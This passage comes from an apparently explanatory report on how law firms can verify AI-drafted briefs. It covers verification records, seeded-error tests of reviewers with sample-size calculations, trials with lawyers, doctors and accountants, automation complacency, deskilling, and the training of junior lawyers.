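For each citation, the record should list the passage, the person who read it, the date and any change they made. It should separate sources that a person opened from sources that only the software opened, because a log of 58 opinions retrieved by an AI doesn't show that any lawyer read them. The firm should also record which tool and version produced the draft.

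These details are useful if someone finds an error. Goldberg Segalla could have used them to find everything Malaty had drafted with ChatGPT and check it before going to court. Its July explanation would then have covered two earlier motions as well.

A record made before filing can also protect the signer. Aycock noted that courts judge whether a lawyer's inquiry was reasonable as of the time of signing. With such a record, a partner could prove that she had read the main cases and sampled the others. If she had to reconstruct her checks months later, she might struggle to convince a judge.

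### Confidentiality, surveillance and box-ticking

The same record can also expose a client's secrets or the firm's failures. A lawyer's prompts may show which arguments she thinks are weak or how much her client would accept to settle. Williams cites a New York court that gave a litigant's prompts only conditional protection as trial preparation, so a firm can't be sure its prompts will stay private. New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and their staff as official records, which may be open to audit and disclosure.

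A firm can reduce this risk by keeping two files. The first would list the citations, who checked them and when, and the firm could show it to a court. The second would hold prompts, searches and notes on strategy. Fewer people would have access to it, and the firm would delete it on a fixed date unless it had a legal duty to keep it. Even the first file could hurt the firm if it showed that nobody had opened a cited case, so some lawyers may prefer to keep no record. They would then have little evidence of the checks they did make.

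Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff. Reading times are a poor guide to how carefully someone checked, and if managers rank people by them, staff will learn to keep documents open longer. The next reviewer needs to know who checked a citation, but not how long it took. To find out whether its prompts work, a firm can study reading times across the whole team without attaching names.

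Staff can also fill in a verification sheet without reading anything, especially just before a deadline. This is harder to do if they have to copy out the words that support each claim instead of ticking a box. According to the Illinois motion, the court in *Barry v. Owens-Corning* had approved a reduction in damages because the award was excessive. Anyone who looked for a supporting sentence would have found the court's statement that it "will not vacate the award or order a remittitur" (a reduction of the award). Software can confirm that the copied words appear in the opinion, leaving the reviewer to judge whether they support the claim.

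## Testing whether professionals catch the errors

A verification record can show that somebody checked a brief, but not how many errors that person missed. A firm can measure this by planting known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in AI output and counting how many its reviewers catch. Most of the major trials of AI assistance measured the quality of the finished work and the time it took, so they don't show how many errors reviewers missed.

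### Running a test

A firm that wants to test how well its lawyers review AI-drafted briefs could proceed in six steps:

1. Choose a narrow task and decide what counts as one output. "Reviewing a brief" is too broad to score, but "deciding whether each cited case supports its sentence" is not.
2. Have at least two experts work out the right answers separately and then discuss their disagreements.
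3. Take real output from the tool, correct the mistakes the experts found, and plant errors of several kinds.
4. Randomly assign lawyers to do the task with or without the AI, and run the AI alone on the same material.
5. Record the time, the accuracy of the final work, the share of right output that reviewers accepted and the catch rate for each kind of error.
6. Have graders score the work without knowing who used the AI.

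Lawyers working without the AI provide the unaided baseline. If they leave out a controlling precedent in 20% of their own memos, a rate of 15% with the AI is an improvement, even if it still seems high. Comparing the reviewed drafts with the AI's score on its own shows whether the reviewers add anything.

| Seeded error | How to plant it | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Replace a real citation with a fictional one | The reviewer removes or replaces it |
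| Altered quotation | Change "may" to "must" | She restores the original word |
| Unsupported claim | Cite a real case on a neighbouring issue | She corrects the claim or the citation |
| Overruled case | Cite a decision that a higher court has rejected | She removes it or explains its history |
| Missing authority | Delete the leading case and the passage about it | She adds it or notes the gap |

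Reviewers should give a brief reason for each change. Otherwise, a lawyer who cuts a paragraph because it is dull would get credit for catching an invented case in it. The firm should use copies of closed files so that no planted error can reach a court.

Agreeing on the right answers may be the hardest step. Williams points out that the correct answer in law can depend on the jurisdiction, current doctrine and the client's strategy. Medical experts also disagree, as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) shows. This is the trial described earlier in which GPT-4 barely helped doctors. Its graders' agreement scored 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A firm can avoid some of this problem by calculating the catch rate only from errors on which its experts agree.

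The test should not contain too many errors. In the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, and a reviewer who meets that many mistakes may start looking for them. But a realistic error rate requires much more reviewing time. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a test with 93 errors needs 1,860 outputs, which would take 93 hours to review at three minutes each. Raising the error rate to 15% cuts this to 31 hours, but reviewers may then catch a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary work.

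### How many errors to plant

Suppose the firm expects a catch rate of about 60% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If each error goes to a different reviewer, the number it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92.2

which rounds up to 93. This gives one overall figure. If the 93 errors are split evenly among the five kinds in the table, the margin for each kind is about 22 points, too wide to show whether reviewers find overruled cases harder to catch than altered quotations.

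Few firms have 93 reviewers, so each reviewer will see several errors. Results from one person tend to be alike, because a careful lawyer catches more of everything. Statisticians measure this likeness with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if catching one error says nothing about whether the same lawyer will catch the next, and 1 if every lawyer catches either all of them or none. When each reviewer sees *m* errors, the number needed rises to

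*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Goh and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.05 to 0.15 when they planned their trial. Their assumption was about diagnostic scores, so a law firm should treat it as a starting guess and recalculate from its own results. The table uses 0.10.

| Errors per reviewer | Errors needed in total | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 |
| 3 | 111 | 37 |
| 6 | 139 | 24 |
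| 12 | 194 | 17 |
| 30 | 360 | 12 |

The firm needs at least ten reviewers, however many errors each one sees. With only five, it can learn how those five perform, but it can't treat the result as an estimate for lawyers in general. The test should also include many different errors. If all 24 reviewers see the same six, the result may depend on whether those six happen to be easy to catch.

Comparing two versions of a tool takes a much larger test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the firm needs about 350 errors for each version, before adjusting for the fact that each reviewer checks several errors. For a rise from 60% to 80%, about 80 errors per version are enough. A small firm can therefore detect a large improvement but will probably have to rely on shared research for smaller ones.

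### Trials with law students

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) describe what they call the first randomized trial of how language models affect people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 60 students at the University of Minnesota each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, some with GPT-4 and some without. The students had several hours of training in using GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it.

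| Task | Change in grade (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 made the students faster on every task but barely changed the quality of their work. Where it did improve quality, weaker students gained most. The students also guessed correctly which tasks it had helped with, without having seen their grades.

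Choi and colleagues argue that these results almost certainly understate how much time AI can save, because tools improve and lawyers get better at using them. But the trial could also overstate the time saved if the students, who couldn't be fined for an invented case, checked less than a lawyer who has to sign the document. The grades don't show how much the students checked, because one who removed three invented cases from GPT-4's draft could get the same grade as one whose draft never contained any.

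*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later tools. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that uses retrieval, and o1-preview is an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that 137 students took part. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, and the tools rotated so that every task was done under all three conditions.

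The published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that AI raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Earlier figures still circulate. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, puts the number of students at 127, and the abstract of an earlier draft of the paper gives gains of 34% to 140%.

The trial's public registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as the quality score divided by the number of minutes the student reported. By this measure, a student who scored 5 out of 7 after an hour without AI and 4 after half an hour with it would be 60% more productive with AI, although her work was worse. Schwarcz and colleagues found that both tools improved quality, so this isn't what happened overall, but a firm shouldn't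 read a productivity gain as evidence that fewer errors got through.

The quality score has a similar weakness because it averages accuracy with analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. A memo that scores 2 for accuracy and 6 for everything else averages 5.2, slightly more than a memo that scores 5 throughout. According to Needham, both tools improved clarity, organization and professionalism, but Vincent's effect on accuracy was mixed.

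The researchers also counted hallucinations in the finished work. *Ready for Primetime*, a press release from vLex, which then owned Vincent, quotes the draft's totals of 3 with Vincent, 4 without AI and 11 with o1-preview. The difference between 3 and 4 means nothing, but the totals suggest that Vincent added few errors. We can't calculate a catch rate from them because nobody reported how many hallucinations the students saw. The students would have caught half of Vincent's hallucinations if it had produced 6, and 90% if it had produced 30.

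OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools for the trial, though neither company funded the research. The researchers registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures before seeing the data.

In a newer trial, reported in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students all used AI to revise a memo, after earlier stages with or without it. Weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers suspect that AI replaced good analysis with something blander. But high scorers also tend to score lower the next time, because some of their scores were lucky, and low scorers tend to rise. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the tool.

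### Doctors with GPT-4 and its successors

Goh and colleagues also tested the AI on its own, which the legal trials did not do. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, far above either group of doctors. The difference between doctors with and without GPT-4 was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

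GPT-4's score of 92% doesn't show what the doctors could have achieved by accepting its advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case, with instructions they had refined over several rounds. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had never used a language model or did so less than once a month. The researchers also didn't deliberately add errors to GPT-4's answers to test whether the doctors would catch them.

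In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases with a customised GPT-4, and had 70 clinicians paste each whole case into it. Some saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Others answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where they and the AI differed.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
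| Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the paper's results, 90% in its abstract |

In both trials, doctors without AI scored about 75%, but the group using AI did better in the later trial. This fits the idea that some doctors in the first trial never saw GPT-4's best answer. But this compares separate trials a year apart, and doctors may have been more used to chatbots by the second.

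The unaided score came from the clinicians' first answers, before the same clinicians saw the AI's analysis. Part of their improvement could therefore come from looking at the case a second time. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have measured that effect.

Everett and colleagues also tracked how the AI changed decisions on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among clinicians who answered first, scores on this part rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These counts come closer to measuring reliance than an average score does, since they show that most changes were improvements. But an unchanged score could mean the clinician ignored bad advice, ignored good advice or already agreed with the AI. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong.

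Everett and colleagues tested diagnosis, but doctors also decide how to treat patients, often without one right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) reports that 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about such decisions, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Experts had agreed on a scoring guide in advance, and this approach is probably the best model for testing legal strategy too.

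### Accountants in working firms

Choi and Xie's study of accounting firms has an advantage over all these experiments because it includes records of real work. In it, experienced accountants stepped in more often when the software was uncertain. But the entries they changed don't show how many other wrong entries they accepted.

A firm could estimate this without planting any errors, by adapting the sampling that lawyers use in technology-assisted review. Suppose software classifies 10,000 transactions and accountants change 300 of them, fixing 240 real mistakes. A senior accountant then reclassifies a random sample of 400 of the 9,700 accepted entries from the original invoices, without seeing the software's answer. If she finds 8 errors, or 2%, the accountants missed about 194 in total. Their catch rate is

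240 ÷ (240 + 194) = 55%

With only 8 errors in the sample, the true figure could be from about 39% to 74%, so the firm would need a larger sample before acting on it. This method uses mistakes the software actually made, and planted errors may not resemble them. It would be much slower for legal research because the senior reviewer would have to redo each search.

### What each study measured

| | Unaided baseline | AI alone | Time | Catch rate |
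|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Yes | No | Self-reported | No, only hallucinations left in the work |
| Goh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everett and colleagues | Yes, mostly from the same people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choi and Xie | Accountants and firms without AI | No | Yes | No |
| Trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | No | No | Fixed limit | Planted errors, but reported average scores |
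| Worledge and colleagues (debt cases) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The default judgment trial comes closest to a complete test because it used real filings with known defects and scored people and the AI separately. Its task was also unusually easy to score, since each requirement is either met or not.

### Whether people improve on the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That would be 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

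Results varied around this average, depending on the task. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved making decisions, but did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. They also outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

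Arithmetic helps explain the second pattern. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right and a reviewer catches and corrects 60% of its errors. She adds 6 right answers, so she improves on the AI only if she makes fewer than 6 of the other 90 wrong. If the AI gets 98 right, the same catch rate adds only 1.2 right answers on average, so to improve on the AI she has to leave almost every right answer alone. A reviewer who is worse than the AI at the task will struggle to do that.

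Newer studies mostly agree. Goh and colleagues' doctors did much worse than GPT-4 alone, and Everett and colleagues' clinicians came close to the AI's score but didn't beat it. The students checking debt cases also scored about the same as their AI. In law, Choi and Schwarcz (2025) found in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* that GPT-4 with the best prompts beat the average student who had access to it, though with basic prompts it performed at the level of a mediocre student. They suggest that removing people from certain tasks entirely may become advantageous.

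That conclusion doesn't follow for most legal work. Unlike an exam, a brief has no answer key, and the lawyer has to verify it whatever her average score. Average accuracy can also rise while the errors that courts punish become more common. The finding that combinations do better at creating content may favour using AI to draft briefs, but neither major drafting trial tested the AI alone, so they can't confirm it.

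### Legal duties without evidence

Williams, who works in New York's court system, argues that lawyers can't meet their duties properly without evidence about the tools they use. Risk analysts ask how often a failure happens, how much harm it does and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Lawyers need to know all three to follow a rule that they verify output in proportion to the tool and the task.

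A tool's error rate isn't enough to judge it by, because a more accurate tool can leave more errors after review. Suppose one tool gets 10% of its citations wrong, mostly by inventing cases, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors. Another gets only 4% wrong, mostly by misdescribing real cases, and reviewers catch 40%. After review, 1% of the first tool's citations are still wrong, compared with 2.4% of the second's.

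Williams finds that New York's rules and guidance call for error rates and independent testing but provide procedures instead of either. Organisations adopt policies, train staff, require human review or appoint specialists, but the specialists also have no settled evidence to draw on. Some run pilots but keep the results private. The courts' technology division approves AI tools as technologically safe, but that doesn't mean they suit a particular legal task. At least one judge devised his own reliability experiments while deciding a dispute. The burden of testing also falls on legal aid programmes, which have few resources for it.

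He then draws up nine things that an evaluation system should provide.

| Requirement | What it could mean for a tool that drafts briefs |
|---|---|
| Failure rates by task | How often it invents, misquotes or misstates cases |
| Workflow measures | How much time and rework it involves |
| Comparison with current practice | Whether lawyers write better briefs without it |
| Measures of typical AI errors | How often it accepts a false premise or is confident and wrong |
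| Thresholds by task | A stricter limit for a filed brief than for an exploratory memo |
| Shared benchmarks | The same public test questions for every product |
| A portable test kit | Software that a legal aid office can run on its own files |
| Methods for establishing right answers | A procedure for questions on which experts differ |
| Conditions attached to each result | The task, documents, jurisdiction and version tested |

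The system should also report results separately for each task, repeat tests when the tool or the law changes, and record where its data came from. It should protect client information, handle long scanned records, and cover different languages and jurisdictions.

Williams goes too far in claiming that no body of evidence supports the duties, with the narrow exception of technology-assisted review. He surveys four studies, none of them a randomized trial of people working with AI. The trials by Choi, Schwarcz and their colleagues meet one of his requirements, a comparison with current practice. The study by Worledge and colleagues meets several, because it measured errors on a defined task, used scanned court filings and compared people with and without the tool.

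But these trials still lack information a lawyer needs before signing. They give no catch rate for misdescribed cases in a brief or precedents missing from a memo, and they don't weigh errors by the harm they cause. Williams is right on these points, but none of his 15 requirements explicitly covers the catch rate, which he calls the most critical measure. A vendor could publish detailed failure rates for its tool without testing whether lawyers notice the failures.

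He also undervalues procedure in some cases. A rule that somebody must open every cited case prevents invented citations whether the tool's error rate is 1% or 20%, so nobody needs a benchmark to justify it. Evidence matters more when a full check would take too long, as it can when looking for omissions, because reviewers then have to choose where to spend their time. The trials with doctors and radiologists, some of which deliberately gave participants wrong advice, show that researchers can measure how people respond to errors. Legal researchers could do the same with errors in a brief's citations and quotations, even if they can't yet agree on how to score its arguments.

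### Students, short tasks and old models

Law students are easier to recruit than partners, but testing them instead could bias the results in either direction. Students may miss more errors because they know less law, and in the mammography experiment the least experienced readers followed wrong advice most often. But students who know researchers are grading them may check more carefully than a partner with a filing due that evening. A firm can measure the difference for its own staff by giving the same test to students and some of its lawyers.

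Short tasks also make checking easier. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' study worked from short cases that clinicians had already summarised, while a litigator may have to find one contradiction in thousands of pages. A trial that lasts an afternoon also can't show how people check a tool's output after it has been right for months.

By the time researchers publish, the tool has usually changed. Choi and colleagues ran their trial in 2023 and published in late 2024. Schwarcz and colleagues tested tools from 2024 and published in 2026. Failure rates from these trials are therefore weak evidence about current products. Catch rates for planted errors should stay relevant longer because the researchers choose the errors, but they also become outdated if newer models make subtler mistakes. For example, if a tool now mostly misdescribes real cases, a test full of invented ones would overstate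 how well reviewers catch its errors.

Researchers can reuse test cases if they keep them private. Goh and colleagues never released their six cases publicly, so Everett and colleagues could reuse them without worrying that the model had seen the answers in training. A firm could keep a similar set and run each new version of its tool on it, and reviewers would only have to score the output. The firm would repeat the slower test with lawyers only when the tool began to make different kinds of mistakes, and would plant those mistakes in the new test.

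## Keeping skill and attention over months of use

Over months of use, reviewers may pay less attention as errors become rare. Professionals may also lose the skills they need to judge the output, or never develop them.

### When errors become rare

*Automation complacency* means paying too little attention to an automated system because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while software monitored its engines, and step in when the software missed a fault. The volunteers overlooked more of these faults when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When their only task was watching the engines, they noticed nearly all the faults the software missed. If the same holds for legal work, complacency is most likely when a tool has been steadily reliable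 and the lawyer checking it has other things to do.

People can also miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so many of those misses may have been hasty key presses.

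Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew that session was a test, which may account for some of the difference. These experiments all used instruments or images, so the size of the effect in legal documents is uncertain.

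Suppose a firm's AI tool gets 10% of 1,000 citations wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 30 get through. The firm then switches to a tool that gets 1% wrong, and the catch rate falls to 40%, so 6 get through. Clients are better off even though reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, but only 3 would have got through if the catch rate had stayed at 70%.

The catch rate could have fallen this far without any change in how carefully the reviewers work. In the table, reviewers catch 90% of invented cases and 40% of misdescribed ones with both tools. The new tool no longer invents cases, so the only errors left are misdescribed cases, which are harder to see.

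| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases caught | 54 of 60 | None to catch |
| Misdescribed cases caught | 16 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| **Catch rate** | **70%** | **40%** |
| **Errors that get through** | **30** | **6** |

Falling attention is still a realistic worry, because errors now take much longer to find. At 3 minutes per citation, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours. Reviewers find an error about every 43 minutes with the old tool and every 12.5 hours with the new one. Someone could check citations for a whole working day, find nothing, and reasonably wonder whether the work was worthwhile.

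### What people report about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who regularly used generative AI at work and gave 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

This pattern could arise because people stop questioning a tool they have come to trust, or because they trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The survey relied on people's own reports of their thinking, and someone who has stopped questioning a tool's answers may not have noticed the change. It also didn't count the errors that respondents missed.

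The survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* has similar limits. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient to reach, and the students answered ten questions in an anonymous online form. Of the students, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to punishment for contempt, while 71.1% had received no formal training in using AI ethically. Students who know the penalty also know what they are supposed to say about checking, so they may have overstated how often they check.

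Coming across fabricated citations may lead students to check more, judging by the survey's results. If it does, better tools will create a problem for training, because fewer new lawyers will see a fabricated citation in their own work.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and the *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot these growths, and counted only examinations done without the AI.

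*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected.

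The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to use AI at random. Other changes between the periods, such as in the season or the mix of patients, could therefore explain some of the fall, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The Hospitalist also reports that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period also tends to have a lower one in the next, with or without AI.

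Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the software's help. If so, the problem was attention more than skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

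| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at finding polyps once they stopped using the AI than before they started. The researchers had expected the improvement seen during AI use to last, but the less experienced doctors' adjusted results were almost the same before and after.

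The trial doesn't show that the Polish result was wrong. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, and they didn't find more polyps with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Among the less experienced doctors, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group also gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

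### Law students working without AI

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested whether using AI early in a project leaves people less able to reason alone later. This is the trial Minnesota Law reported, in which AI-assisted revision improved weak memos and harmed some strong ones. About 100 second- or third-year students worked on an unfamiliar subject, obligations that stay with an object when its owner sells it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks.

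| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the law from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the law to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the memo from the previous task | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The researchers told the early-AI group to upload the sources to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ask for a summary of the law, then read the sources, check the answer and ask follow-up questions. This group wrote much better summaries. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the average student with AI was at the 71st percentile for quality, and the average student without it was at the 25th. The early-AI group also scored higher on the client's problem, although the researchers had predicted that it would do worse once it lost the tool.

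Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains the result in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview. The early-AI group's advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo. He takes this as clear evidence that AI helped students understand the law better and that this understanding carried over.

But students could consult their first memo while they worked on the client's problem, so the early-AI group may simply have had better notes. The two groups scored almost the same on a multiple-choice test taken without notes (averaging 3.86 and 3.88 out of six), which supports this explanation, though six questions are too few to detect a small difference in understanding. Either way, early use of AI did no measurable harm within the session.

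A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo by hand. Schwarcz replied that the sources filled only 12 pages and that the control group averaged 69 minutes, which he took as a sign that students had enough time. But an average so close to the limit could equally mean that many students ran out of time. If so, AI helped partly by saving time under pressure, which would still matter to lawyers with deadlines.

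Schwarcz suspects that the strong memos got worse because students were tired after almost three hours and missed small changes in wording that made their analysis less precise. He has no data to confirm this.

Schwarcz's experiment took three hours, so it couldn't measure the long-term loss of skill, which he considers a bigger risk. He expects senior lawyers to lose less because they have already formed their skills. If the Polish decline is real, long experience protects people less than he expects.

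### What an organisation can monitor

A firm can look for both changes with records it already has and some regular tests, but each measure can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers change fewer outputs | The tool makes fewer mistakes |
| Sources opened | Reviewers open fewer cited passages | They already know the cases |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers catch fewer | The latest errors are harder to see |
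| Periodic unaided work | People do worse without the tool | They had harder cases |
| Tests after a model update | The new version makes more mistakes | The questions no longer resemble the firm's work |

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 70 of 1,000 citations with the old tool and 4 with the new one. If they had still caught 70% of errors, they would have corrected about 7 on average, with a 17% chance of correcting 4 or fewer. The firm therefore couldn't tell from the override rate whether its reviewers had become careless. To find out, it would have to recheck a sample of the citations they accepted.

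Opening a source is weak evidence of checking, because a lawyer can open a case without reading it. If managers set a target for sources opened, staff can meet it by clicking on sources they don't read. A sudden drop in the number opened is still worth asking about, especially if reviewers stop opening the cases that a brief's main argument depends on.

Planting errors directly tests how well reviewers catch them, but it also raises the error rate, which may make reviewers more watchful. Adding 20 errors to 1,000 citations that already contain 10, for example, triples the rate. Extra watchfulness can be useful, and airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags partly to keep screeners alert. A firm that planted errors in live files would need software to remove every one before anyone signs the document.

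A firm should also be slow to react to monthly changes in the catch rate. If 20 lawyers each see two seeded errors a month, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Over three months, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. Both margins would be wider after adjusting for each lawyer seeing several errors.

After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. Such practice can reveal a decline across a group more easily than in one person. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before they had AI and 34 afterwards. Over 40 examinations, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could easily score anywhere from 14% to 42%. Working unaided may also deprive patients of useful help, as it would have for patients of the less experienced Norwegian doctors. Recordings of past examinations may therefore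 be a better test.

A model update can change the kinds of errors a tool makes without changing its overall error rate in tests. Suppose both versions of a tool get 5% of citations wrong, but the old one mostly gave wrong page numbers and the new one mostly misdescribes cases. Reviewers who have learned to check page numbers will now look for the wrong kind of error. The firm should therefore break test results down by type of error and tell reviewers what has changed. It should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule, since a vendor may update a model without announcing it.

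When reviewers catch fewer seeded errors than before, though the errors are of the same kind and difficulty, testing them in a quiet session with nothing else to do can help narrow down the cause. If they do as well as before in that session, they probably still have the skill but are paying less attention during normal work, and fewer interruptions or shorter review sessions might help. If they also do worse in the quiet session, they may need practice.

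### What juniors need before they can check

A junior lawyer who always starts from an AI draft may never acquire the skills that a senior lawyer might slowly lose. Lawyers would most readily hand over routine first drafts and summaries, which are also the tasks juniors have traditionally learned from. Bednar and colleagues warn that new lawyers may not learn "to sit with a hard question, to trace an argument through its premises".

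Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year students and holds their exams where they can't use it, but he wants students to practise with it in later years. He admits he has no data showing that this order works better. The reasoning is plausible, because a student who has never built a legal argument has little to compare the AI's argument with. Schwarcz and his co-authors advise lawyers and students to use AI mainly on work they can assess and explain on their own (University of Minnesota Law School, *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author*, 2026).

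A firm could have juniors do one task in five by hand and then compare their work with an AI draft. In the earlier example, where a task took 30 minutes by hand and 20 with AI, this would reduce the average saving from 10 minutes per task to 8, before counting the time for the comparison. Juniors would also need a senior colleague to explain which differences matter, or they may assume that the more polished version is right.

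Juniors also need to see how the tool fails. The firm could collect real errors from its own files, including invented cases, misdescribed cases and missing precedents, and have juniors find each error before reading the explanation. This would give them some of the experience that the Indian students got by accident.

Before a junior lawyer reviews AI output for a client, a supervisor could ask her to defend the argument without using the tool or looking at the draft. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas suggests a similar test for any lawyer. A fluent junior might pass it and still miss errors, so her firm should also check which errors she catches in a draft containing planted ones. If she reliably notices when the draft misdescribes a case but not when it omits one, she could review citations on her own while a senior colleague continues to look for omissions.
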